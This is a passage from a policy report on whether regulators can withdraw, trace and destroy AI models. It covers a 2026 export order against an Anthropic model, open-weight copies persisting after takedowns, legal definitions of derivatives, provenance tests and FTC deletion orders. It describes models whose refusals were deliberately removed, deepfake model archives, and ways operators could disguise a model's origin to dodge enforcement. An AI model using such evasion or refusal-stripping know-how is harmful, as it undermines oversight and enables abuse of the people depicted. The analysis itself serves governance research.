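Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 Act, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked who would decide when access could resume, and by what criteria.

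At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He also said that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

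Some critics questioned the motive for the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* saw the order as an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute. The quick restoration fits his account somewhat better, but the government had stated no reasons or criteria, so neither Anthropic nor anyone else could determine the motive at the time.

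Few of the critics objected to the government having the power to order a model withdrawn. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, which is roughly what the AI Kill Switch Act would attempt.

### Why it worked within hours

Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours after the letter arrived. It could act that fast because it controlled every legitimate way of accessing them. The company was also easy for the regulator to pressure. It is based in San Francisco, within reach of American prosecutors, and it had a lot to lose. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it held federal contracts, and it had recently filed for a stock market listing. Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing.

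These pressures were not enough by themselves. Even with its listing ahead, the company refused for most of that Friday to take Fable down voluntarily. It complied when it received a formal order that carried penalties. Other developers may now need less persuading. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model after only a request, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

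The order would have been much harder to enforce against an operator determined to evade it. Anthropic had good reason to expect its models back, so it had no motive to rename them, move them abroad or pass them to another company. As far as anyone has reported, it was also the only party with the weights. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to access the earlier Mythos model without permission, but such intruders lose access when the provider shuts the service down. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the same letter would have closed its own service three days later but left every downloaded copy working. Even with a hosted model, users kept the answers they had collected in those three days, and a developer could use them for distillation.

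The order also did not cover other models. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it that same night from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The shutdown denied attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere only if they could have pushed Fable 5 well beyond what Amazon demonstrated. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. The Commerce Department can enforce that requirement by letter far more easily against OpenAI or Google than against the Chinese developer of Kimi.

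## What can an order achieve once the weights are in other hands?

In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers it had approved individually. Early the next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the weights. Torrent users send pieces of a file to one another, so a court or company has no central server to close.

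Meta tried to remove the copies it could reach. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a repository called llama-dl for breach of copyright. Other users had made linked copies of it, known as forks, and Meta's agent alleged that most of them infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub could do this because it records which repository each fork came from, but nobody keeps such a record for torrents.

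Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, in August 2024, according to a notice that the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted under the title *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. No regulator is known to have ordered this. Other users put the same files back under a nearly identical address, and by April 2025 their page showed 3.77 million downloads. A copy of the page from November 2025 showed 2.36 million. Since the figure fell, it must cover a recent period rather than the page's lifetime. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

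The removal caused some inconvenience. When aki0327 reported in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that the original page was gone, someone replied with the address of the copy. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another user, ZXC172, offered an archival copy while warning that the model was several generations out of date.

The people who shared LLaMA broke Meta's terms, but the licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5 allowed redistribution. Most popular models now allow it too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carried permissive open-source licences, which let anyone copy, alter and pass on the weights. Only 21.2 per cent came with an acceptable-use policy. Any restrictions a developer does write may not last. *Anatomy of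 a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 analysis of 1.86 million models, found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people fine-tune one model from another. A developer that obeys a withdrawal order may therefore have no legal right to make anyone else stop.

### An order against the service: DeepSeek in Italy

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order.

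Ten days before the order, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a permissive licence. The order did not cover them, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own servers, or use it through another firm's cloud.

The Garante was concerned with what happened to Italians' data, and someone who runs R1 on their own machine sends none to DeepSeek, so it was reasonable to cut off the service and leave the weights alone. The same order would have done very little if the concern had been something the model could do, such as help with a cyberattack, because a downloaded copy would have the same ability.

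### How fast variants multiply

By the time a regulator acts against a popular open-weight model, other people will usually have published variants of it. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) traced the derivatives of the 100 most-downloaded base models on Hugging Face from each month of 2024. Excluding derivatives with hardly any likes or downloads, it found 66,935 from 805 base models, an average of about 83 each, all published within a year of the base model.

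The largest families grow much faster. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, so the two companies are presumably counting different things. At Hugging Face's rate, the Qwen family gains about 4,000 derivatives in the 15 working days that Article 79 of the EU AI Act can allow an operator to correct a system. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so an order against one of them would concern only some of these derivatives.

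Liu and colleagues also found that derivatives published later collect fewer likes, roughly 10 per cent fewer for each 100 days of delay, and concluded that developers have a reason to publish quickly. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts, because they collected all the likes in February 2026 and models published later had less time to earn them.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of model downloads go to variants at least two derivations away from their base model. Recognising such a variant is a separate problem for investigators.

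People also compress models and repackage them in formats that run easily on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied this practice among models whose built-in refusals someone had deliberately removed, and found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Only 24 per cent of the people who made the originals also repackaged models, so deleting a maker's account leaves most of the copies in place under other people's names. Some copies are on another service, Ollama, which lets users download and run a model with one command.

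10a Labs concludes that these models persist whatever happens to the original page. That follows from where the copies are, but the company did not track removals to test it. Distribution may have a weak point, though, because by the company's count three accounts made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. One of the three, responsible for 11 per cent, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing all three would not remove half of the models, since several accounts may have copied the same one. The work is also automated enough for somebody else to take over. Removing three accounts would still be far less work than pursuing more than 1,000 separate makers.

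None of these counts includes private copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company can download a model once, serve it to any number of users from its own machines, and count as a single download. Cloud firms also keep their own copies. Automated software tests, meanwhile, inflate the counts by downloading the same small models repeatedly. A regulator therefore can't work out from public figures how many people hold a model it wants to ban.

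### The Civitai ban

The best-documented mass removal of models involved image generators that imitate real people. Most are LoRAs, small add-on files that steer an existing image model towards a particular face or style. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai at the end of 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Of some 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Many creators signalled that they meant the models for sexual images, and the researchers found no sign that the women had consented. A person could make a new LoRA on a consumer computer in as little as 15 minutes.

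In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it began removing the models. Users had already started organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they used that period to move more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A few months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had searched both sites for deepfake versions of two leading image-model families and found fewer than 200 on Hugging Face and almost 1,900 on Civitai.

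Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a public search tool that led users from the Civitai archive to the copies. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it links to them, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. When Transformer published a follow-up in 2026, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, some or all of those uploaders' files were gone, but most of their accounts remained.

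The 5,000 models saved on Hugging Face are about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban may not have eliminated most of the rest, because models were also saved on other sites. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to models from a 4chan board where people request fake nude images. Nearly all of the 1,451 explicitly sexual models they found were on one archive site, and 63 per cent of the models on that site had been deleted at least once from their original host.

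The count included only links that still worked, so it missed any model that had vanished completely and cannot give a survival rate. It shows that deletion often fails, but nobody has tracked a list of banned models from the day of the ban to see how many can still be found.

There are also signs that users moved elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools on 4chan in July and August 2025 and suggests that the Civitai ban may have caused it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines finished images and videos instead of models. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill against such material, and within a week a large deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, closed after losing a critical service provider. The researchers used activity in other pornographic sections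 of three rival forums to estimate how much deepfake sharing those forums would have had without these events. Sharing showed no lasting fall on any of the three and rose above the estimate on all of them, although on one the rise began before the events. The study did not measure how much sharing was lost when MrDeepfakes closed, so the total may still have fallen.

### Can a government sanction code that nobody controls?

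The nearest legal precedent comes from cryptocurrency. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which pools many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers made the main contracts immutable by giving up the ability to change or delete them. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it, and six users sued.

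In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users of Tornado Cash. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own and keep others out of, and that nobody can keep anyone out of an immutable smart contract. The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court found that the program was not a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties who agree and there was nobody behind the program to make an agreement. It was not a service either, because people used it as a tool without anyone's labour. The judges accepted that criminals could misuse such software, but left it to Congress to update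 the law. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

A developer whose open-weight model faced sanctions under the same statute would cite the case. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop anyone from using them, just as the creators of Tornado Cash could not stop anyone from using their software.

But the comparison works only for the published model in general, not for any particular copy. Each copy of the weights is on a disk whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it. No single participant in a blockchain can delete a smart contract, because the whole network stores and runs it. Someone must also choose to run the weights and supply a computer. The court's reasoning therefore gives little protection to a cloud company that sells access to a banned model, since the company has its own customers, contracts and servers. The court was also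 interpreting one word in one American statute, and the EU AI Act's powers over operators do not depend on whether a model is property.

The smaller a model is, the less its need for hardware helps enforcement. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI while it runs and found that controls at commercial providers lose their force when people run models on consumer hardware. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) account for about three-quarters of downloads. Many of these will run on a good home computer, but R1, with 671 billion parameters, will not. For a model of R1's size, an order against hosts could achieve something that sanctions on Tornado Cash's code could not, but for a small model the two cases look much more alike.

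### What an order can still gain

If an order cannot remove every copy of a model, it might still make the model harder to find, leave it without updates, make it more expensive to run, or drive away commercial users. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

An order is most useful for making a model harder to find. 10a Labs found that new GitHub applications using models with their refusals removed rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the big increase in the supply of such models, and coincided with Ollama becoming an easy way to install them. Of the applications' documentation pages, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama and 14 per cent mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. This is a correlation, but it suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install, and that a model missing from the convenient catalogues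 would lose some of them. Little is gained when a copy appears in the same catalogue under the same name, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benefit therefore depends on whether repositories keep copies out, and what the law can require of them is a separate question.

Cutting off updates reduces a model's use slowly, and more for some kinds of model than others. Meta published few new Llama models in the year to March 2026, though no order forced it to stop. Lambert and Brand tracked open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different hosts. Llama's share of the traffic fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, as users moved to newer models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some use of Llama surely continued. Llama also remained the basis of about a tenth of new derivatives.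 Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of downloads three years after its release. Users who want the best available model will fairly soon leave one that no longer gets updates, but hobbyists with a familiar tool and many add-ons have much less reason to switch.

Higher running costs should deter people, but no study has measured how much an order raises those costs or how many users give up as a result. The nearest evidence is indirect. Cui and colleagues note that a leading image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model 24, and think this helps explain why images still outnumber videos on the board they studied. But a third of the material was video, so the expense did not keep determined users away. People without the equipment asked others to make videos for them.

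Commercial users have the most to lose from defying an order, since they have customers, auditors and assets. In April 2026 two US House committees began investigating American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Their first letters went to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The committees are examining what it means for national, cyber and economic security when companies build such models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive information.

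Companies that have built on a model may find it hard to obey an order quickly. A firm that has fine-tuned Qwen on its own records and built products around the result must choose a replacement, retrain it, and test everything again. A regulator may have to give such firms months to comply, during which they would lawfully keep running the model it considers dangerous.

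## How can a regulator tell that a variant is the banned model?

An order against a model has to specify how much someone can change the model before the order stops applying. The regulator then needs evidence that the order covers a particular file, or a service running on somebody else's servers. Existing legal definitions fit shutdown orders imperfectly because they come from laws and proposals with other aims, mainly deciding which developers owe safety duties or compensation.

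### Where the law draws the line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used the amount and cost of computation to distinguish a new model from a derivative of an existing one. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have made a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Lesser changes would have produced a "covered model derivative", as would making an exact copy or combining a copy with other software.

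Read literally, though, the bill left out the most common kind of derivative. Its clause on fine-tuned copies applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a hobbyist fine-tuned for $300 would not have been a derivative. This looks like a drafting slip, since it exempted the versions closest to the original, but a hobbyist facing enforcement would still rely on the literal wording.

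The European Commission (2025) addressed a similar question in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A model still counts as the same model after its provider, or someone acting on the provider's behalf, changes it, including by distillation, compression or merging. An outsider who changes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale danger from the most advanced models). The Commission's rough indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original that carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that does not.

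The Commission expects few modifications to cross this threshold at present, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning usually takes little compute. The high threshold spares small developers much paperwork, but it weakens the Commission's withdrawal power under Article 93. An outsider who lightly fine-tunes a banned model and serves the result is not a provider, so the power does not reach them, and the original provider does not control the copy. A national authority would instead have to act against the product built on the copy. Williams and colleagues warn more generally that rules that bind only the original developer may leave a regulator unable to intervene when that developer's precautions fail.

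According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission could therefore argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards significantly affected systemic risk, and treat whoever did it as a provider, however little compute it took.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute offered to American state legislatures in 2026, judges a change by its effect rather than its cost. The developer of an advanced model is liable as its manufacturer unless an outsider has made a "substantial alteration". The developer must prove that the alteration materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration was the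 proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning never counts, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known the release would make possible. A company that publishes its model's weights would therefore struggle to avoid liability for a variant that no longer refuses requests, because people routinely make such variants.

For a shutdown order, the effect of a change is a better guide than its cost. But a regulator could not use this definition as it stands, because it applies only after harm has occurred. It also depends on what the developer could foresee, which is a fair basis for blame but has little to do with whether a variant is still dangerous.

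### How a model falls between two thresholds

Another weakness of compute thresholds is that a developer may avoid them by reaching the same ability as a model above the threshold in two steps, or with less compute. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers this weakness in detail.

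Under SB 1047, for example, fine-tuning apparently counted only if the starting model was already a covered model. Someone could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model would have been trained with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations without becoming a covered model.

The EU's rules are harder to avoid in this way because the AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning before release. But a gap remains when two unconnected companies split the training. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Company B then adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 1.19 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. Because B used slightly less than a third of A's compute, neither company has the extra duties under the Commission's rough indicator.

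Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They get this figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute. In their version, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they treat a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest reliable improvement. That requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), an increase of about 14.4 per cent, which they round up. Company B's addition, at 32 per cent, would count.

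This is a sensible way to detect disguised retraining, but a general improvement in prediction is different from a new danger. The paper cites research in which one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original compute. Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability even more. One student model, MiniMA, took about 50 times less compute than its teacher, Llama 2-7B. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when they assess a model built from another.

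All these thresholds measure how much work the modifier did. This makes sense for deciding who should write a safety report, but for an enforcer, the less someone has changed a banned model, the stronger the case for treating it as the same one.

### Evidence from the file

The simplest evidence is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical copies of a file have the same hash, whatever they are named and wherever they are stored, and two different files practically never share one. A repository can automatically check every upload against a list of banned hashes. This check needs only the file, but it fails if the file has been altered at all. For example, compressing a model to run on a laptop changes its hash, even if no one meant to evade the ban.

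Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models share an origin by comparing their weights directly. Training starts from random numbers, and the units inside a network have no natural order. If two laboratories separately train models of the same design, a unit in one model would resemble the unit in the same position in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't move them. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the two are in the same position. If the positions match far more often than chance allows, the two models share an origin.

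The researchers tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of a chance result was too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equal to 37.5 per cent of the training of its ancestor, Llama 2. If one outside developer had done all of that further training, it would have crossed the Commission's one-third threshold and become the provider of a new model, but the weights would still have shown where the model came from.

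The basic test can only compare models of the same design, and someone can defeat it by rearranging a model's weights in ways that do not affect its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which compares how the two models' units respond to the same text. It works across different designs and still identified a related model after the researchers had retrained one of its layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of one model came from another.

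The sturdier test has no mathematical guarantee against false matches, so the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. They report no false positives, but one of the four scores was 0.027, which would count as a match at the conventional cut-off of 0.05. An expert witness who used that cut-off would eventually accuse someone wrongly. This is not a serious problem, because real relatives score almost exactly zero and a regulator could set a much stricter cut-off.

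The test also cannot tell a parent from a child or a sibling, which matters if the banned model is itself a fine-tuned version of a popular one. Suppose a regulator bans a variant of Llama that someone trained to write malicious code. Every other model fine-tuned from the same Llama would match it, including a harmless translation tool. The regulator would need more evidence, such as dates or a closer similarity to the banned variant than to the original Llama.

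### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also mark a model before release by training it to respond in a distinctive way to a secret input. Anyone who knows the secret can test a suspect service by sending that input as an ordinary request, without seeing the weights. Alternatively, the developer can adjust how the model chooses its words so that software can detect a statistical pattern in its text.

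These marks suit a hosted model better than an open-weight one. The adjustment to word choice often happens as the model runs, so anyone with the weights can run them without it. A mark inside the weights travels with every copy, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) points out that such marks have limited resistance to ordinary customisation. Planting them can also make the model worse. Most importantly for enforcement, they have to be planted in advance, so a regulator who bans a model already in circulation cannot add a mark to the copies.

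### Evidence from a model's answers

If a suspect model is available only as a service and carries no mark, the regulator can still study its answers. A test by Nikolić and colleagues relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text the same way its parent does.

1. Choose random sentence openings, leaving out any that nearly every model would complete identically.
2. Send each opening to the suspect and to the possible parent, and record the first token that each produces.
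3. Calculate the share of openings on which the two agree.
4. Do the same for the suspect and a set of control models, which are similar in kind to the possible parent but unrelated to the suspect.
5. Declare a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the banned model on 1,500 of 3,000 openings and with the closest control on 1,000. That gap is far too large to be chance, so it counts as a match. A gap of 1,030 to 1,000 could be chance, so it would not. Each added control raises the risk of error, so the researchers use a standard correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 per cent.

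The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 openings, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships (its recall). When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as a regulator enforcing a ban would, precision rose to nearly 100 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the controls. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision on the more varied of two collections fell below 10 per cent. Two medical models may resemble each other because both learned from medical texts, and if the controls are all general chatbots, the test can produce a false match. Using more openings did not solve this, because the test found more real derivatives but also picked up faint similarities between unrelated models.

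No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for the largest models. The researchers also assumed that whoever modified the model was not trying to hide its origin, and left deliberate disguise to future work. This is a large gap because the operators a regulator most needs to identify have a reason to hide where their model came from.

A variant may also have several ancestors, through a merge or a chain of fine-tunes. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to identify them. The test compares the suspect model with a pool of candidates and checks whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain. If so, it sets that candidate aside as a probable ancestor and repeats the check on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out. The researchers used 455 models with up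 to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the test found both in 96 per cent of cases. It named 2.1 candidates on average, so it rarely included a model that was not an ancestor.

Such accuracy takes many prompts. The researchers sent each model 100,000, although their results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. In general, detecting a difference in similarity half as large takes four times as many prompts, so distant relatives take many more to identify than close ones.

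Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a company could use the test to defend itself by showing that its model has no significant link to any candidate. In their trials, unrelated models scored very differently from derivatives. But a court should be cautious about this defense because the test could miss a link, especially if the company has had time to disguise the model.

### Why most matches could be wrong

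High precision in a study does not imply high precision in a search of a whole repository, because the researchers' samples contained many true derivatives, whereas a repository may hold very few derivatives of any particular banned model.

If a site hosts 1,000,000 models and 500 are derivatives of the banned one, a test that detects 90 per cent of derivatives will find 450 of them. If the test also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unrelated models, it will flag about 1,000 of those. Only about 31 per cent of the flagged models would be derivatives, so deleting every flagged model would remove more than two unrelated models for each derivative.

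A second test with the same error rates changes the result, but how much depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

| Rule for flagging a model | Derivatives found | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test matches | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| Both tests match, with independent errors | 405 | About 1 | Over 99% |
| Both tests match, but the second repeats a fifth of the first's false flags | 405 | About 200 | 67% |
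| Either test matches, with independent errors | 495 | About 2,000 | 20% |

Two tests that both rely on a model's answers would probably share many errors, because unrelated models with similar training data could produce false matches on both. Comparing weights would be a much better second test wherever the regulator can get the files. Requiring two matches also means missing more derivatives, 95 in this example compared with 50 for one test.

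Narrowing the search first can help just as much. Many people who upload a derivative name the model they started from, so a regulator can find those derivatives without any test. Suppose other clues, such as an upload date or a complaint, then produce a shortlist of 10,000 models that includes 400 derivatives. The same single test would flag 360 of them and only about 10 other models, so 97 per cent of the flagged models would be derivatives. At 3,000 questions per model, testing the shortlist would take 30 million questions, compared with 3 billion for a million models.

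Qiu and colleagues describe tests of this kind as a first screening before slower checks, such as expert examination. Enforcers should use them the same way. A match is a good reason to ask an uploader for records or weights, but it is not enough on its own to justify deleting the model.

### Lineage or capability

All the methods above test whether one model descends from another, but a distilled model may not descend from its teacher. A student model usually starts from its own random numbers and inherits none of the teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues class the pair as independent. Some small models do start as trimmed copies of larger ones, as Llama 3.2-3B did from Llama 3.1-8B, and a student made this way from its teacher would match it. Tests that compare answers might also detect a resemblance, but both studies of such tests define a derivative as the product of lighter changes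 such as fine-tuning, so their error rates are weak evidence about students. Investigators would probably need other evidence, such as account records that show someone collecting the teacher's answers in bulk.

A regulator could avoid the problem by writing the order to cover any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever its origin. An early draft of SB 1047 partly did this by covering models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if they took less compute. The legislature later replaced this test with the compute and cost thresholds, a change that the blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought severely weakened the bill. Tsalidis also defines advanced models by what they can do, including after fine-tuning, but the definition might include many ordinary chatbots. It covers any model that can work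 across at least two areas of human thought and could, without meaningful human control, cause harms such as death, serious injury or severe psychological harm.

Capability definitions catch distilled and rebuilt models, but they also catch models whose developers have done nothing wrong. An order against every model that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5 would also have covered the OpenAI and Chinese models that Anthropic tested. The models a definition covers can also change over time. The AI Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. A model that meets the definition this year may fall outside it in two years, even if it is no safer.

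A lineage test is narrower and easier to prove, which suits an order against a particular model, especially as courts expect an order to make clear what it forbids. Its main fault is that it also covers harmless descendants. A regulator could deal with this by presuming that every descendant falls under the order until its holder shows that the dangerous ability is gone. Tsalidis' bill similarly puts the burden of proof on the developer. The holder would know best what they had changed, but might struggle to prove that the ability is absent rather than hidden, particularly if a little more fine-tuning could bring it back.

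Such an order would still not cover models distilled from the banned one. To cover them, a government would need a general rule about the dangerous capability, and that rule would have to apply equally to developers who had never used the banned model.

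## Can a regulator order a model destroyed and check that it was?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to destroy AI models since 2021. Most of these cases concern data the company had no right to use, and none concerns a dangerous capability. They are still relevant to shutdown orders because they show what happens when a regulator tells a company to give up its weights permanently.

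### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. The FTC alleged that the company automatically switched on face recognition for all users outside three US states and the European Union, and gave those users no way to turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. According to JOLT Digest, Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision.

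Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order on 7 May. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) think this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both unlawfully obtained data and the intellectual property built on it. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, complained that the agency had previously let offenders keep such technology. He wrote in a statement that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*).

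The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* calls the models "Affected Work Product", which it defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary pictures of a person's face. Read literally, the definition would cover a model trained on ten million images even if only one of them showed an Ever user. It would probably also cover a model fine-tuned from an affected one, since the same photos contributed to both. A model distilled from an affected one is a harder case, because it may never have processed the photos.

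Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the models, along with any face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) made without the user's consent. It had to confirm the deletion of each category to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order does not require an outside inspection.

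The order binds Everalbum, "also doing business as Ever and Paravision, and its successors and assigns". Within months, in September 2021, the company changed its legal name to Paravision. The order would have continued to apply anyway, because a change of name does not create a new legal person, but naming Paravision removed any doubt. The company must also tell the FTC within 14 days of a merger, sale or dissolution that may affect its obligations, so the agency may learn of a sale only afterwards.

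In May 2022 Paravision's chief executive, Doug Aley, signed a sworn compliance report. In it the company confirmed in one sentence that it had submitted its deletion statements on time, without saying how many models it had destroyed or how. Aley also swore that the technology the company now sold did not use data from Ever's users. The company had trained it on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and pictures bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. Paravision described this technology as among the highest ranked in the world, so deletion had evidently not put the company out of business.

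### Rite Aid and the orders since

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of them. The agency sued in December 2023, and a federal judge entered an agreed order on 26 February 2024 (FTC, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*).

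The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, direct third parties to do the same, and have its chief executive certify compliance every year. The Everalbum order did not require the company to contact third parties, so Everalbum did not have to pursue copies that its business customers might have held.

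A company that has destroyed one model can lawfully buy or train another without breaking a deletion order. The ban also barred Rite Aid from using a replacement for five years, whatever data its supplier had trained it on. When a regulator objects to what a system does to people, as the FTC mainly did here, the ban is the more important part of the order.

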